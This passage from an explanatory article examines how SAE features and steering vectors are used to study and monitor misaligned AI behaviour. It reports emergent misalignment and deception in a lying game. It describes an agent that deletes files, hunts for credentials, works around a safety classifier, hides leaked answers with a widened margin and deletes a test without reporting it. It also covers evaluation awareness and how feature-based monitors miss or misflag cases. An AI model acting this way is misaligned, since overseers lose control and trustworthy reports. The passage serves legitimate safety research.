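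One precaution is to compare the changed activation vectors with natural ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the changed vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths were 0.91 to 1.10 times those of the originals. The length ratios fall within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. The similarity figure is weaker evidence, because 90% of natural pairs were between 0.997 and 1.000, so a similarity just above 0.99 would be lower than that of most natural pairs. The planted-pathway results also show that staying close to natural activations does not rule out an unusual mechanism.

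Steering activations in a straight line can take them through values the model doesn't naturally produce, even when the endpoint is natural. If the activations for the twelve months lie on a circle, the midpoint between January and July is the centre, where there is no month. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead steers along the curved surface on which natural activations lie.

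### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

Even without these problems, a group that detects a concept may be the wrong group to steer with. A unit's activation depends on the weights through which it reads the residual stream, but its effect on the output depends on the direction it writes and on how later layers use that direction. A feature can therefore be active on the word "hair" without making the model write about hair, or make the model write about hair without being active on the word.

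Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each SAE feature, they found the 20 vocabulary tokens that its direction would promote most if fed directly into the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the tokens activating the feature most strongly that appear in this list.

For the output score, they greatly amplified the feature while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They then took the listed token that ranked highest in the model's predictions for the next word. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the score is the change in

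$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

caused by the amplification. If the token is at or near the top of the ranking, $P$ is almost equal to its probability.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its listed tokens were forms of "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength produced fluent sentences about hair.

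In a random sample of 100 features per layer, high input scores typically appeared in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both. A group chosen for its response to labelled texts may therefore contain mostly input features. Such a group can detect the concept well but have little effect when amplified, so failing to steer the model with it is not evidence that it fails to detect the concept.

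Choosing features by output score improved steering, but the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Arad and colleagues used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether steered replies contain the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. The combined score ranges from 0 to 2.

| Steering method in Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
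| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Arad and colleagues report that their filtered features scored two to three times as high as AxBench's original figures. Compared with their own repetition of AxBench's experiment, the scores rose by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also seem to leave out concepts whose feature failed the filter, whereas the other methods were scored on every concept.

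Choosing features with clear labels doesn't ensure that they will steer the model well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models. They measured how well a language model could predict each SAE's feature activations from written descriptions, and how well the features steered the model. The rank correlation between the two was 0.30, so the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs. Among features selected for a large effect on the next word, the correlation was about zero.

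The distinction between reading and steering also applies to whole directions. The best direction for detecting a concept may subtract some units to cancel shared noise. For example, a cooking detector may give the chemistry neuron a negative weight. Steering along that direction would also push the chemistry neuron down, although real cooking texts leave it unchanged. The difference in means is closer to how activations change on real texts.

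This reasoning fits *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which compared directions for three concepts in three models. In all six main combinations, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was. When the comparison covered more layers, the best steering and probing directions for truthfulness and sentiment also differed in 59 of 60 combinations.

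Some concepts hardly respond to steering with the difference in means. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering could raise the probability of the target answer by 0.77 for continents in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts related to whether a number is odd or even, the typical change was below 0.01. The paper attributes such failures to directions that separate the classes inside the model but are not aligned with its output.

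### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Researchers at OpenAI combined both kinds of evidence to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious replies to unrelated questions. They first looked for features whose activation changed, then tested what those features did.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects, with about 6,000 examples per subject. They trained other copies on correct answers. The copies then replied to 44 prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money, and a language model graded the replies for malicious intent or for promoting illegal or unethical acts.

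To find the features involved, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on a middle layer of the model. They ranked the features by how much their average activation on the 44 prompts rose after the bad training, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent replies to 10% or less. Steering in the opposite direction with the same ten features reduced misalignment in the badly trained models. This is a useful check because they made the final selection by how much misalignment the features produced in the original model.

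The strongest was feature 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving the model a role to play. The rise in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the subjects tested (an AUROC of 1). Averaging the activation over a single prompt was enough to separate them.

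This result concerns differences between models, not between individual replies. The ranking that led to feature 10 used nine of the badly trained models, so the comparison was not fully independent if it included them. The models were also similar in other ways, since all started from GPT-4o and were briefly trained on artificial data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easier than a realistic audit because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could produce it reliably.

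In models trained on a mix of correct and incorrect data, the feature's activation increased substantially when only 5% of the data was incorrect, while the models' misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests. A higher activation can therefore be an early warning, though it does not mean that the model already misbehaves on the usual test.

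How much a feature's activation rose was a poor guide to how strongly it steered the model. Features are numbered from the largest rise to the smallest, and the ten that steered most strongly included numbers 89, 340 and 573 but none of the first nine. The features also had different effects. The toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas feature 31, for sarcasm and satire, increased factual errors. Wang and colleagues did not combine the ten into a group score, and a plain average could give the same value to models with different faults.

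Such an average would also miss features that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Several were related to a helpful assistant persona, and the tests linked them causally to aligned behaviour. A score for misalignment might therefore need to subtract some features and add others.

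### Tracing the features back to data

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn and the Lamarr Institute repeated this kind of analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained one copy of each model on harmful answers and another on good answers about the same subject, so that comparing the two would remove changes that come from the subject alone. From the features that changed most, they then chose about 30 candidates per model using the features' labels.

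Of the 126 candidates, 25 produced misalignment when amplified. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, gave a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% after training that model on harmful answers. Steering can therefore produce more of a behaviour than the training it is meant to explain.

Vetter and colleagues also ran a control that many steering experiments lack, steering with 50 features per model drawn at random from the same pool of strongly changed features. In the three models with reported averages, the best rate for a random feature averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by label. The labels were useful on average, even though four out of five chosen features did not produce misalignment.

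Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature's activation had changed and how strongly steering with it affected the model's behaviour. The amount of misalignment a feature could induce also didn't predict how much steering against it would remove. In Gemma 2 9B, the feature that induced the most misalignment raised it to 35%, but steering against that feature did not reliably restore good behaviour across subjects. Steering against another feature reduced misalignment to about 1%. The strongest inducer was therefore probably not the main cause of misalignment in the models trained on harmful answers.

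They then looked for training data that might have formed these features. The models' training data are not public, so they searched a million web documents for the ones with the highest average activation for each of 23 features. Many of these documents were about villains, domination or manipulation. Sarcasm features were most active on mocking texts about many different subjects.

Training each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated a feature raised that feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases. In eight of those cases, the feature was among the 200 that rose most. But training on the human-written documents did not reliably produce coherent misalignment, even after Vetter and colleagues removed web clutter and turned the documents into answers to prompts. The highest misalignment rate with these edited documents was 4.6%, with 32% of replies incoherent.

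Training instead on new questions and answers that a language model wrote, inspired by the same documents, raised the misalignment rate to as much as 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of replies incoherent. Similar pairs based on random documents gave 4.0% in the same model at the same learning rate, so both the content and the form of the data seem to matter.

In the first of these experiments, the feature's activation rose but coherent misalignment did not follow. This only partly separates the feature from the behaviour, because models trained on raw documents often produced text that looked like a web page instead of an answer, and the test does not count incoherent replies as misaligned.

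### Does a shift in the internal reading carry over to the answer?

In Harada and Hamada's experiment on personality neurons, the probe shifted much more than the model's own answer, but the two tests changed different sets of neurons. They changed neurons only in layer 16 of Llama 3 8B for the probe test, and roughly 138,000 neurons across the whole model for the answer test.

With only layer 16 changed, the model almost never named the targeted trait in its answer. The like-for-like gap is therefore even wider than it appears in the main results.

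Part of the explanation may be that the MLP neurons write into the same residual stream vector that the probe reads. Forcing many of a trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their activations on that trait's statements therefore moves the vector towards what the probe learned to recognise. The change must then pass through 16 more layers before it affects the answer, and other components can outweigh it there. Harada and Hamada attribute the weak effect on the answer to this distributed processing.

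Raising the activity of one trait's neurons mostly shifted the probe's output to that trait. Lowering the activity of the correct trait's neurons mainly spread the probe's output across the other traits. When the aim was to make the model answer "Agreeableness" or "Negative Emotionality", it often answered "Extraversion" instead. Harada and Hamada suggest that this happened because those groups share neurons with the Extraversion group, which overlapped more with several other groups.

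But they report no comparison with random neurons, so the model might just tend to answer "Extraversion" when something disturbs it. The experiment shows that the internal shift partly carried over to the model's answer, which was only a one-word label for a questionnaire statement. It does not test whether the model would write in a more extraverted or agreeable way.

### Destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

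A more realistic test used records of a model doing programming tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview analyses destructive actions in these tasks, meaning hard-to-reverse actions that the user had not authorised, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. Anthropic ran the experiments on earlier versions of the model, in which such actions were more common.

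The researchers took real transcripts from internal use, cut them off just before a destructive action, and had the model continue them many times. During the continuations, they added emotion vectors, built from stories as Sofroniew and colleagues did, or persona vectors, made by contrasting activations from prompts that give the model different personalities. They measured how often the model stopped to reason before acting and how often it took a destructive action.

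| Vectors added | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions (peaceful, relaxed) | Less | More |
| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | More | Fewer |

Anthropic's researchers found the effect of emotion somewhat unexpected. They suspect that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks.

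They then checked whether the same pattern appeared without steering. They compared the model's activations just before destructive actions with those just before it stopped to reason in otherwise similar transcripts. Before the destructive actions, average activation was higher for the positive-emotion vectors and lower for the negative-emotion and careful-persona vectors. These correlations matched the direction of the steering effects for all three groups.

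This agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Steering shows that the vectors can affect the behaviour, and the unsteered transcripts show that their activation differs before the behaviour occurs. But the comparison cases were moments when the model was about to reason, so the averages may reflect whether the model will pause more than whether it will do something destructive. A model that acts quickly and harmlessly might have the same averages. Group averages also do not show how well a score would identify individual destructive actions. In addition, the researchers had selected these vectors from a larger set because of their steering effects.

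### When a stronger feature means less of the behaviour

The system card also describes a case in which a feature was active during a behaviour, but amplifying the feature made that behaviour less likely. In one transcript, the model searched for credentials it had not been given so that it could complete a task. An SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points during the search and peaked when the model proposed the most intrusive method.

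Amplifying the feature strongly suppressed the model's search for credentials. The model often described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Steering against the feature also reduced the search, but in this case the model no longer considered looking for credentials and tried to finish the task by ordinary means. The refusals occurred at steering strengths well below those that made the model's text incoherent, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The experiment steered a single feature, but averaging several such features would not in itself prevent the same effect.

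In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the unwanted action and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the content of an action and a negative judgement of it. At low levels, the content may prompt the action, and at high levels, the judgement may lead to refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", which supports this explanation. But the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, so the explanation remains tentative.

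An invented example shows what this means for a score. Suppose the model acts badly only if the idea comes up and it does not then refuse:

$$P(\text{act}) = P(\text{idea})\,\big(1-P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{idea})\big).$$

| Activation of the feature | Idea comes up | Model refuses if it does | Model acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Low | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Medium | 80% | 20% | 64% |
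| High | 100% | 90% | 10% |

The action is equally rare at the lowest and highest activations. If a quarter of all transcripts fall in each row, the feature's AUROC for predicting the action is 0.53, barely better than guessing, even though the feature strongly affects what the model does. Flagging only the highest activations would catch mostly refusals.

A higher score therefore may not mean more of the behaviour. The model may be about to act, about to refuse, or reading about someone else who acts. The feature can still help detect risky situations, because its natural activations may rarely reach the level at which refusal replaces the behaviour. Using the score to measure how likely the action is would require checking the behaviour at several levels of natural activation, because comparing averages cannot show whether the behaviour rises and then falls as activation increases. Steering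 at a single strength can mislead for the same reason.

For some concepts, a steering vector may have the opposite of its intended effect from the start, as Tan and colleagues found in earlier work that *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes.

The causal effects of individual features can also change as a model's training continues. Anthropic found that they often differed between the pretrained version of Mythos Preview and the version after post-training, the later stage that shapes the model into an assistant. It also found no clear relation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in its activation, as Vetter and colleagues found in open models. A group that passes a causal test on one version of a model therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

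## What goes wrong when labelled features are used to monitor a model?

A monitor built on SAE features reads a model's activations as it runs and raises an alarm when features for a worrying concept, such as deception, become very active. A developer often chooses these features by their labels, because an SAE can have millions of features and labelled examples of real misconduct are scarce. A label may describe something other than the behaviour the developer wants to catch. Even with accurate labels, most alarms can be false because serious misconduct is rare.

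### How automatic labels are made

A language model usually writes a feature's label from the passages on which the feature is most active. The tokens that the feature's direction makes more likely in the output also help identify what the feature represents. Anthropic labelled most features this way for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), but people labelled some features of special interest.

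The procedure works well for concepts that can be recognised from a passage alone, such as French text. Deception often can't be, because whether a statement is a lie depends on facts outside the passage.

| Text | About deception? | Is the writer deceiving anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| A novel in which a spy betrays a friend | Yes | No |
| A news report on false election claims | Yes | No |
| "I was at home all evening", written by someone who was out | No | Yes |
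| "I was at home all evening", written by someone who was at home | No | No |

A language model that sees only these passages can tell the first two from the others but cannot tell the last two apart. A feature that is active on the novel and the news report will probably get the label "deception". If there is a feature that is active only on the false alibi, it might get a label such as "statements about being at home", and a search for "deception" would miss it.

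### Deception labels in a lying game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared deception labels with what happens when a model lies. The researchers adapted the board game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret teams. An invented transcript placed the model in the sixth round as the Fascist Leader, with the other players demanding to know its team. The game had a law against lying, but the incoming president could pardon anyone who broke it. The model could admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and possibly win.

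All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only two games and none more than 30. Six models also played a version with snails and slugs instead of political parties, and all six lied at least once. The main prompt included instructions to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, and bluffing is normal in such games, so the results are weak evidence of how often models deceive people in ordinary use. The game is still a useful test of labels, because the model's true role is given in the prompt and its claim is therefore known to be false.

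DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at features from the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2.

| Label of the feature | Activity during the lies |
|---|---|
| Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |
| Deception and betrayal | Silent in most |
| Falsehoods in political speech | Silent in most |
| Deception and manipulation | Silent in most |
| Misinformation in news contexts | Silent in most |

The lack of activation is less surprising if these features respond to topics, because a player who claims to be a Liberal is not writing about misinformation in the news. An average of the five features would mostly reflect the secrecy feature, which may respond to the game itself because the game is about secret roles. A good control would be to have the model make the same claim truthfully, as a Liberal. The paper's main results include neither this comparison nor the features' activation rates, so they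 do not show that the secrecy feature detects lying.

The paper also describes steering experiments with more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. In the snail version, the model kept claiming to be a snail whether these features were at their lowest or highest setting. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool could affect what the model wrote about.

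These results do not rule out an internal representation of lying. The relevant features may have other labels, or other parts of the network may produce the lie when one feature is suppressed. The two experiments also used different models, so the inactivity of the Gemma features does not explain why steering failed in Llama.

### Finding features from behaviour instead of labels

The alternative is to start with examples of the behaviour, find the features that differ, and read their labels afterwards. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried this with 149 prompts in which a model acting as a stock trader can use inside information. They sorted the responses of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into those that made the trade, those that identified the trade but did not make it, and refusals. Most were refusals. They then ranked SAE features by the absolute difference in mean activation between the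 responses that made the trade and the refusals.

The paper reports clear separation between the two groups, but its evidence is heatmaps and t-SNE plots, which draw high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep similar points close together. t-SNE does not measure how well a detector would classify new responses, and the paper reports no accuracy on held-out data. The prompts combined phrases from a shared library, so some of the clusters may reflect wording. Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about it.

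The features that best separated the groups have labels that describe the subject and format of the text, such as "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". An order to buy shares naturally contains a quantity, but a refusal may not. Features from a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, also separated the groups, even though that model had not produced the responses. This makes it more likely that the features reflect differences in the text than a decision to break the law.

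A small informal study, posted on a forum, used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model (a model that scores replies during training) and to hide that it did so. For each of 3,573 prompts, the study compared one response that concealed this aim with one that admitted it. It averaged the model's activations over each response, passed the average through an SAE, and tested whether each of the 65,536 features differed between the two kinds of response.

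With that many tests, some features would differ by chance. The study therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance level by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6\times10^{-7}.$$

It reports that 43 features passed. One of the five it lists as examples has a p-value of $4.5\times10^{-6}$, though, which misses this cut-off.

A very small p-value can come from a small difference measured on many texts. The strongest feature listed has a p-value of about $5\times10^{-30}$, which corresponds to a test statistic $z$ of about 11.4. The published code treats the two sets of $n=3{,}573$ responses as independent, so the separation in standard deviations is roughly

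$$d \approx z\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 11.4\sqrt{\frac{2}{3573}} \approx 0.27.$$

If the activations were normally distributed, this would give an AUROC of about 0.58. A combination of all 43 features might do better, but the study did not test one on new responses.

The strongest feature was often active on stock phrases where an assistant calls itself an AI language model, and another was often active on praise for the user's question. Such phrases may be common in evasive answers, but honest answers contain them too. The praise feature also differed between the two sets in the original Llama model, by about half as much, so some of the signal existed before the model learned to conceal anything.

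The differences disappeared when the study averaged over the whole conversation instead of the response alone. Both responses in a pair follow the same conversation, so including it adds many identical tokens to both averages. The study also had the model read existing responses instead of writing its own. The features may therefore respond to evasive text that the model reads, and they might not be active when the model generates a response that conceals something.

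### The monitor used while training Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used labelled features on a much larger scale to monitor the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers listed concepts such as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline wrote contrastive pairs for each concept, which the researchers used to find matching SAE features. They also added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts. The choice of features therefore did not depend on labels alone.

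During post-training, they regularly sampled transcripts and took each feature's maximum activation over the whole transcript. They applied the quantile rule to each feature, flagging a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A pipeline based on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story in which a character deceives someone. People reviewed the most concerning of the remaining groups.

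The removal step addresses the difference between a topic and a behaviour, but it relies on a language model to read the transcript. If the language model mistakes real deception for fiction, the monitor misses a case that the feature had caught. The maximum also tends to be higher for longer transcripts, so the calibration set needs transcripts of similar length to those being monitored. A feature's usual activation can also change during training, so a threshold set early may later flag far more or far less than 1% of harmless transcripts.

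Anthropic gives three examples of what the monitor found:

| What the model did | Label of the active feature |
|---|---|
| Searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its task | Strategic manipulation |
| Used an application finder to run shell commands when its browser tools were not enough | Snooping and stealthy investigation; security bypass |
| Emptied files because it had no tool for deleting them | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing |

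In the third case, a bug had left out the deletion tool, and emptying the files was a valid solution to the task. Anthropic was still concerned that rewarding the model for this could teach it to ignore restrictions it represents as moral. But this concern depends on the label being right. The feature could also respond to apologetic language or to doing something improperly, and neither would mean that the model represents its action as wrong.

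The examples show that the monitor can find episodes worth reading, but not how often it is right, because Anthropic reports neither the share of flagged transcripts that were concerning nor how many concerning ones the monitor missed. The researchers sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor revealed, but they never used feature activations directly as a training signal. Rewarding a model for keeping a feature's activation low could change how the model represents the behaviour without stopping the behaviour, and the monitor would then stop working.

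### When two internal readings seem to disagree

An active secrecy feature does not necessarily show that the model considers its action wrong. In one session Anthropic analysed, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a script with a dangerous permissions setting. The model agreed that the block was appropriate. It then planned to leave the setting out of the script, include a place for the user to add it at launch, and explain this in a comment.

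While the model wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, though the text mentioned none of these. The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate and required by the task. The classifier blocked the workaround too, and the model then wrote a script without it.

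According to Anthropic, the features detected that the model was getting around a check, but not that the model considered this wrong. If so, both readings can be correct. They also come from different moments, because the descriptions are from when the classifier first blocked the model and the secrecy features were active later, as the model wrote the plan. The verbalizer is not fully reliable either, since it can invent details. A group score built from the secrecy features would have been high in this session, but reading it as evidence of guilty intent would have been a mistake.

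The features were more informative in another session, in which some database records held the answer and the instructions put them off limits. The model wrote a search that was accidentally too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active during the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active after the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked number with a wider margin of error than it needed, so that the result would not look suspicious, while features for avoiding suspicion were active. This order of activations is consistent with an accident followed by a cover-up. However, the model also wrote out its reasoning about the margin, so a person reading the transcript could have found the cover-up without the features.

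A monitor can also miss a concept because the SAE has no feature for it. In a third session, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. It deleted a test file that its changes had broken and did not mention this in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model never wrote about grading. Anthropic found features for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. The descriptions may be partly wrong, and the task prompt mentioned rewards. But if Anthropic is right, monitoring labelled features would not have revealed this kind of reasoning.

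### How many alarms are false

Monitoring more features increases the chance of catching a problem, but it also increases the number of false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags a transcript whenever any of 50 features does, and each feature flags 1% of harmless transcripts. The monitor would flag about 39% of harmless transcripts if the features' errors were independent. Features for related concepts are often active together, so the figure for a real monitor would usually be lower.

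If the features' errors are independent, each feature can flag only about 0.02% of harmless transcripts, or one in 5,000, to keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%. A calibration set of 1,000 transcripts is far too small for setting those thresholds. It is easier to combine the features into one score and set a single threshold on it, because that threshold accounts for any correlation between the features.

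Even a single good alarm is usually wrong if the behaviour is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of transcripts with the behaviour, $r$ the share of those that the alarm detects, and $\epsilon$ its false-alarm rate. The chance that a flagged transcript really contains the behaviour is

$$P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)\epsilon}.$$

If the behaviour occurs in one of 1,000 transcripts, the alarm detects 80% of cases, and the false-alarm rate is 1%, then

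$$\frac{0.001\times0.8}{0.001\times0.8+0.999\times0.01}\approx0.07.$$

The table illustrates this with 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain the behaviour. The second row adds 49 independent alarms for unrelated concepts, each flagging 1% of all transcripts. The third row uses the single alarm followed by a filter that removes 95% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real cases.

| Monitor | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
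|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 50 alarms | 88 | about 39,500 | 0.2% |
| One alarm and a filter | 72 | 50 | 59% |

The extra 49 alarms catch eight more cases, but only by chance. The filter, which plays the same role as Anthropic's removal step, makes the alarms far more useful, but it also discards eight real cases. It would help less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the feature.

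Some real behaviours are much rarer than one in 1,000. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports that it monitored the model's internal use and found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of 0.01%, the same single alarm would be right less than 1% of the time.

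A low share of correct alarms is a bigger problem when each alarm blocks the model or is treated as an accusation than when the monitor only ranks transcripts for people to read, as it did for Mythos Preview. Finding 80 real cases with the monitor means reading 1,079 transcripts, compared with about 80,000 if people read transcripts at random.

### Features for test scenarios in Claude Sonnet 4.5

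A model may recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it, which makes this evaluation awareness difficult to monitor. If it does, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic investigated evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by looking for features that had become more active during training.

The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version from post-training with the final model. For each of several sets of prompts, they ranked the features by how much their average activation per token had risen. Four features stood out on tests for misaligned behaviour, and people wrote the labels for all four:

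| Label | What the feature responds to or promotes |
|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | False statements and invented terms; promotes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" |
| Fictional content and entities | Promotes "fictional" |
| Machine-generated text | Text that seems synthetic, standard or nonsensical |
| Rationalism and AI safety | Discussions of AI safety and of the Rationalist movement, an online community interested in the subject |

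The first feature had the largest rise of all on one set of honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. For these honeypots, the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone, so the rise could not have come from the model writing that the scenario looked like a test. Feature activations hardly changed on ordinary web documents.

The four labels describe properties of artificial scenarios and don't mention evaluation. The link to evaluation awareness is Anthropic's interpretation. A large rise is not specific evidence of evaluation awareness either, because the ten largest rises on the same honeypots also included features for word fragments and for colons in structured data.

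The researchers tested whether such features affect behaviour by steering the model against ten SAE features, including these four, and against four directions made from contrasting prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt introduced a fictional scenario and the other a real one. They used 100 honeypot prompts, on which the unchanged model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action.

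| Direction suppressed | Mentions of being tested | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 80% | 0% |
| Ten random SAE features, one at a time | Smaller decrease | 0% |
| Features and directions linked to evaluation awareness, one at a time | Significant decrease | 0% to 5% for most, at most 8–9% |

Steering with random features at the same strength as the chosen features produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect does not come from disturbing the model in just any direction. The effect was still modest, since 1% is a single prompt and even the highest rate was below the roughly 11% of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.

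The result also depended on the scenario. Suppression raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, but the rate stayed at zero on scenarios about financial crimes. In many of the failures, the steered models went along with harmful instructions or a leading scenario, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing hidden goals.

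A feature that promotes "fraud" and "suspicious" may help the model notice wrongdoing as well as artificial scenarios, so suppressing it could make the model less alert to both. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its features and directions represent ethics directly, but cannot rule it out. In one example, with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the data policy. This counts against a simple loss of alertness, because the model had noticed the violation. However, strong steering can weaken a model's reasoning, and amplifying a feature can suppress the behaviour it is associated with, so the effect at one steering strength may not show what the feature normally does.

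### A score made from the four features

The researchers also tested the four features as a group score. They took ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts from the early version of the model, averaged each feature over the tokens, and added the four averages:

$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_{i,t}(x).$$

The score differed modestly depending on whether the model mentioned being tested. Among responses that did not mention it, the score predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour.

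The responses contributed to these scores, so the features may partly have reacted to what the model had already written. The scores were even weaker predictors when calculated from the prompts alone. Each of the 100 prompts then has a single score for all ten of its responses, so the score cannot explain why one response to a prompt is misaligned and another is not. The plain sum may also have given too much weight to whichever feature has the largest activations.

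In this case, a group of features that affects the model's behaviour when steered was a poor monitor of its behaviour without steering. Suppressing a feature can push it far from its usual value, whereas its value may naturally vary little between honeypots. Many other parts of the model also influence whether it misbehaves.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed the suppression experiment to use directions from contrasting prompts about recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The control directions came from contrasting ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving and another about it leaving. These controls match the tested directions more closely than random SAE features would, because the same procedure produced both. Suppressing the test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and had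 limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

Anthropic also compared two ways of detecting unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview: a linear direction built from prompts with and without a mention of testing, and the activation verbalizer. Their results were only weakly correlated. The verbalizer flagged such awareness in about 0.3% of roughly 2,700 turns from ordinary internal coding sessions, compared with several percent of turns in artificial tests. A lower rate in ordinary sessions is expected, but nobody has transcripts in which the model's unspoken awareness is known, so Anthropic cannot calculate an AUROC for either method or tell which is right when they disagree.
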